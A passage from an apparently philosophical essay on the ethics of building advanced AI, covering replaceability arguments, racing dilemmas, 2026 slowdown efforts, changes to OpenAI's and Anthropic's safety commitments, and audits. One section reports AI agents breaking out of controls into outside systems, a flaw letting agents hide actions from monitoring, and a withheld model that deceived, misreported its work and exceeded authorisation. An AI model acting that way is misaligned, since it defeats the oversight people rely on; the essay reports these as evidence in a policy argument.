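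The same reasoning reduces the good a safety researcher can do by staying. If her replacement would be 95 percent as good, most of the safety work would get done without her. She can't count the full value of her work as a reason to stay and also excuse the harm because someone else would do the job anyway. She has a stronger reason to stay if her replacement would be much less careful, as George's would.

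Safety work may also speed up AI development. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This technique helped make models profitable by making them better at following instructions. The paper also discusses an argument by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that by preventing small accidents, safety researchers may remove warnings that would build public support for a ban on advanced AI.

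Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let serious accidents happen for the sake of a ban that may never come. They would rather use workers' anger about losing their jobs to AI, and they suggest that people who want a ban might even support faster automation for a while. They admit that this is ethically dubious. A defender of double effect would object that this strategy uses the workers' hardship as a means, whereas a company that automates jobs to save money may foresee that hardship without intending it.

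A resignation can draw public attention to a problem as well as create a vacancy. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that worries about AI safety became mainstream after Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Not every resignation will get this much attention, but an employee who plans to leave should consider what she could say and who might listen.

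Employees are also much harder to replace as a group, since a company can find one new researcher fairly quickly but not a thousand. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If each of them keeps working because she is replaceable, they may together build something they could have stopped.

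### Does a rival's wrongdoing excuse you?

A Kantian will say that a rival's willingness to do wrong doesn't make it right for you to do it too. The maxim of building a dangerous system before a rival does is also hard to defend if everyone acts on it. A hired killer might say that if he turned the contract down, someone else would take it. Even if that were true and he needed the money, hardly anyone would accept this as an excuse.

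If people have rights against being killed or endangered, each person who might kill someone owes it to him not to, even if somebody else would kill him anyway. McMahan's Altruistic Killer case supports this view, since most people think you may not shoot a man even if an enemy is about to murder him. By the same reasoning, people can object when a careful company endangers them, whatever its rivals are doing.

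A consequentialist will answer that the careful company, unlike the hired killer, makes people safer. Suppose a gunman is about to play Russian roulette on you with a twenty-chamber revolver holding four bullets. A woman can take his place, but only if she does the same with three bullets. She would expose you to a 15 percent risk of death instead of 20 percent, and you would surely want her to do it. If she refuses because she won't point a gun at anyone, she respects your rights but leaves you in more danger.

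This is a strong reply, and many people who believe in rights could accept it. The right is yours to waive, and here you have good reason to. But the woman replaces the gunman, while a careful AI company usually joins other companies that keep building. Such a company is more like someone who points a second gun at you and says that the first gunman will copy her and take out some of his bullets. If he does, you may be safer, but you would probably want some evidence first, especially if she is being paid to take part.

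If you refuse to accept the risk, a consequentialist can treat your refusal as a mistake, provided her estimates are right. Someone who believes people have a right not to be put at risk has to ask whether the company could get consent from the people it endangers, or could justify its conduct to each of them without their consent.

The replaceability argument also works only for a company that would stop if its rivals did. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible because authoritarian states would keep building, Anthropic has a reason to take part. But if a pause would be undesirable even if everyone joined it, Anthropic would want to build AI even without rivals. It would then have to show that the benefits are worth the risk, and could not justify building by saying that others are less careful. thezvi would like Amodei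 to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties.

### Why companies might fail to slow down together

The replaceability argument depends on the claim that others won't stop. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". If this means that nobody can choose otherwise, it is false, since people decide what to fund and build. Häggström accepts that companies may race because they believe someone else will do it anyway, but he denies that this automatically excuses them. He thinks this reasoning, combined with short-term commercial incentives, resembles always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

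Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison, which doesn't quite fit founders who care mainly about safety. Suppose a founder thinks her rival is less careful than she is, and estimates the risk of a catastrophe as follows.

| | Her rival slows down | Her rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **She slows down** | 5% | 25% |
| **She races** | 8% | 20% |

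If her rival slows down, she should too, because 5 percent is better than 8. If he races, she should race too, so that he doesn't get to dangerous systems first. On these numbers, she should slow down if she is more than 62.5 percent sure that he will. If he has a similar view of her, both could race even though both would prefer to slow down. Independent inspectors might solve this by showing each founder what the other is doing.

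Inspectors won't be enough if either founder cares so much about profit or fame that she would race even if her rival slowed down. Then there really is a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to make racing less attractive, for example by banning it.

### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

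Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. A copy of the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Perhaps some of the anonymous signatories feared what their employers or colleagues would think.

In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal from lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who urged the companies to work together without waiting for further legislation. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed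 the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected companies to hold back new capabilities from the public, not to slow their research. Holding back releases would do little about systems that are dangerous before they are released.

Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. So if the customers win, each company may still slow down alone, which each says it can't risk, but the law will forbid the agreement that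 would make slowing down feasible. Amodei had written that this kind of coordination would need a government waiver, but Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

President Trump rejected the slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors could give the companies some of the assurance they lack about each other, but auditors can't force any company to slow down.

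### The United States and China

Even a law that bound every American company would leave China free to race. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to prevent this partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Chip restrictions could give American companies time to be careful, but they may also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

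The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

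Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to always keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and nothing the leaders announced would limit how fast either country develops AI.

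These talks make it harder to claim that China would race regardless of what anyone else did. They don't show that China would slow down, and neither government has yet offered to slow down if the other does.

### What companies owe if they cite their rivals

On 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments and audits, and the companies' leaders again asked for shared rules. Ya Libnan reports that he also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence. The company complained that it must make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its own pause in September had come at "a real competitive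 cost".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks Amodei's plan would protect large companies from competition, because they can afford audits that small ones can't. This could be true even if the plan also made AI safer. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the most powerful systems.

By early December, Congress had passed no law requiring all AI companies to slow down. A company could still say truthfully that its rivals would go on building if it stopped, but its own conduct affects how long this remains true. If it lobbies against a rule that would bind everyone, it can't fairly use the lack of a rule as its excuse. If it tells politicians that a slowdown is impossible, it may help make one impossible. A company that sincerely builds only because others do should be willing to promise publicly to slow down under a law that also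 binds its rivals, and to let inspectors check that it does.

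## What developers' stated intentions are worth as evidence

A company can promise to slow down if its rivals do, but nobody will rely on the promise without a reason to believe it. Even people who think aims don't directly affect permissibility need to know what a company is likely to do next.

A laboratory's statement of good intentions is weak evidence that it won't use its system to seize power. Suppose we think a laboratory is equally likely to be the well-meaning one described earlier, with a 1 percent chance of later seizing power, or the ambitious one, with a 30 percent chance. Our estimate of the risk is then 15.5 percent. The founders then announce that they want to benefit humanity. Well-meaning founders would certainly say this, but ambitious founders would say it too, perhaps 95 percent of the time, so the announcement lowers our estimate only to about 15.1 percent. To learn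 more, we need evidence that ambitious founders would find hard to fake.

### Whether a company can intend anything

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can have intentions of its own. On their account, an agent needs a picture of its surroundings, goals, and the ability to use that picture to pursue those goals. A simple robot that stands fallen cylinders upright meets this standard, and a company with a board and a strategy can too.

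List and Pettit show that a company's views can't always be those of most of the people who run it. Suppose three directors agree to release a model if, and only if, its safeguards work and the tests of those safeguards are reliable.

| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the tests reliable? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
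| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself. It could vote only on the two conditions and accept what follows, but then the company would release a model that most directors want to hold back. If it votes only on the release, it has to act as if one of the conditions had failed, although for each condition, most directors think it holds. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

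Some philosophers prefer to treat a company's intentions as shorthand for how its members act together under its rules. This makes little difference to outsiders who want to predict the company's conduct, because on either account a founder's sincerity doesn't determine what her company will do. They have to look at its charter, who owns it and can replace its leaders, what it rewards people for, and what it decides. Its decisions are most informative when its aims conflict, since a company that never has to choose between safety and revenue can truthfully claim to pursue both.

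### OpenAI's Charter and corporate structure

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of developing it could become a race without enough time for safety. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise would typically take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

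Unlike most companies, OpenAI promised to help a competitor win, provided that competitor was value-aligned. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified and work out the details case by case, so outsiders could hardly tell when it had to keep the promise.

OpenAI also designed its corporate structure to support its aims. A nonprofit controlled the business, and investors could earn only a limited return. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without this cap OpenAI might have an incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

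OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Sam Altman had told employees that May that he expected the company to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. These reasons may well explain why investors wanted different terms, but they don't address the worry behind the cap, because a company with many rivals has more reason to release a dangerous system early.

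OpenAI's mission statement also changed. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compares the versions year by year and finds that the 2024 version doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The removal is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims changed, especially since the Charter, which includes a commitment to safety research, was still on its website in June 2026.

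The promise to help a rival is more important. OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift from the Charter's concern with safety towards who shares in the economic benefits. Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality, and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, putting OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project could make things worse.

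These reasons may be sincere. But dropping the cap made it easier for OpenAI to raise money, and dropping the promise made it easier to keep competing. Anyone who relied on the Charter in 2018 was relying on terms the company could later abandon.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic restated this in 2024 as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, then dropped the pledge in February 2026.

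The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for more powerful models might be impossible for a single company to implement. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own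 AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and deserves some credit for announcing the change.

The company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research:

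- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

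Neither promise covers a close race between several careless companies, which may be the most dangerous situation. In such a race, Anthropic may argue that it adds little to the risk its rivals already create. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the company must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must also approve. These requirements at least make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the replaceability argument in private.

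In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic can truthfully reply that it always intended to revise the policy, but that means its pledge to pause was weaker than it sounded, because the company could withdraw it before having to pause. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the new version three more times.

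The old pledge still had some value as evidence. Anthropic says that, to comply with its own policy, it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. By its own account, it could do this at a reasonable cost. The pledge seems to have influenced its conduct under those conditions, but we can't tell how Anthropic would have behaved if keeping the pledge had meant falling behind.

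### The pauses and the withheld release of 2026

Both companies did pause some training for safety reasons in 2026, after AI agents they were training or testing got past their controls and into outside computer systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

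OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found several weaknesses in an earlier review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

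These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it wants to, even if its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence about why it stopped, because a company that cared only about profit might also have paused to avoid the lawsuits and regulation that another break-in could bring. Suppose a company committed to safety would pause after such an incident 95 percent of the time, and a purely commercial one 70 percent of the time. If we initially thought the two equally likely, the pause should raise our confidence that the company is committed to safety from 50 percent to only 58 percent. An 11-day pause also doesn't show that the company would accept a year's delay.

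How a company responds to a danger that has not yet embarrassed it is a better test. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

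OpenAI withheld the model just before its annual developer conference, when it would have been useful to have a new one to show. If we were 50 percent confident beforehand that OpenAI was committed, how much the decision should raise our confidence depends on how often a merely commercial company would do the same. If a committed company would withhold such a model 90 percent of the time and a commercial one only 30 percent, our confidence should rise to 75 percent. But a commercial company also has a reason to withhold a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, because customers don't want one. If it would do so 60 percent of the time, our confidence should rise only to 60 percent. The earlier incidents had also put OpenAI under scrutiny, so we still don't know what it would do without that scrutiny if a dangerous model were popular.

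### Why sincere people can be wrong about themselves

A developer can be honest about her aims and still mislead us about the risks, because she may have misled herself. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes influence how they assess evidence.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each student privately guessed what a judge would award and earned a bonus for an accurate guess.

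Some students learned which side they were on before they read the evidence. On average, those representing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than their opponents did, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Both groups read the same evidence and had a financial reason to guess accurately. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how students interpreted the evidence.

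Most people at an AI company learn which side they are on before they read the results of its safety tests. The students had a small amount of money at stake and had known their roles for less than an afternoon, while a founder may have spent ten years on her company and own a large part of it. The experiment gives us reason to doubt that sincerity or expertise would protect her from bias, though it doesn't show how biased she is.

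Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives. Häggström opposes Amodei's policies and could be wrong about his motives. But Altman admitted that something similar happens in the industry when he wrote, in the same blog post, that AGI "makes people do crazy things".

Commercial pressure can also change what a company does without changing what anyone there believes. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Suppose a safety team wants three more months of tests, the sales team has promised customers a new model, and a competitor is about to release one. The chief executive might compromise on six weeks. If the same thing happens before every release, the company will test far less than anyone there intended.

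Companies also change their leaders, and a successor who takes over the models and computers may not share her predecessor's intentions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Whichever side was right, anyone who had been counting on those directors to restrain the company could no longer do so.

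### What would make an intention credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can make their promises more believable by giving up the power to break them. An AI company could do this by supporting a law that binds it, or by signing a contract that others can enforce. For example, it could hand a billion dollars to independent trustees, who would give the money away if the company released a system without their approval.

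Anthropic would reply that a rigid promise can do harm when circumstances change. A company bound by a promise to pause might have to let a reckless competitor take the lead. This is a serious objection, but the trustees, rather than the company itself, could release it from its promise if they agreed that pausing would make things worse. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether the safety arguments of all leading developers are good enough.

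Outside auditors can help only if they don't depend on the company they are checking. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then polluted less.

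Smoke is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, so even honest AI auditors may miss serious dangers. But Gujarat's old system resembles one in which each AI company hires its own auditor. Anthropic's policy partly protects against this conflict of interest. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and can publish their criticisms as long as they keep certain information confidential. However, the company still chooses them. The policy also requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers the most powerful kind of model and leaves out important information. These conditions did not apply to any of Anthropic's models in February 2026.

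The best evidence of a company's intentions is a loss that it accepts for the sake of safety and that a purely commercial company would have avoided. If OpenAI had helped a rival build AGI first, as its Charter envisaged, that would be strong evidence of its intentions. A developer would give similar evidence by delaying a popular and profitable model for a year because its staff had found a danger that no customer would notice. We might have to wait a long time for such an example, so promises and audits are still worth having.

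### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September is only a page long. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, it commits them to four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

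Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new legal requirements. It may still acquire some legal weight indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A signatory that failed to hire an auditor might then find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful.

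The accord's most useful part is its promise of outside audits, since the companies currently do much of their own testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will develop the standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the experiment in Gujarat supports her concern.

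The timetable agreed in December has a related weakness. The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for minimum standards, so the companies can choose the auditors before settling what the auditors will check. CNA also reports that the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January to review whether they have complied.

The accord also requires little sacrifice. Companies have to pay for audits and fix any problems they reveal, but none of the four layers requires them to delay a release or stop training. A company that mainly wanted to avoid stricter laws would have as much reason to sign as one that wanted to make AI safe, so we can infer almost nothing from the signatures about which kind of company signed. We will learn more if an auditor objects to a profitable model and the company has to choose whether to release it.
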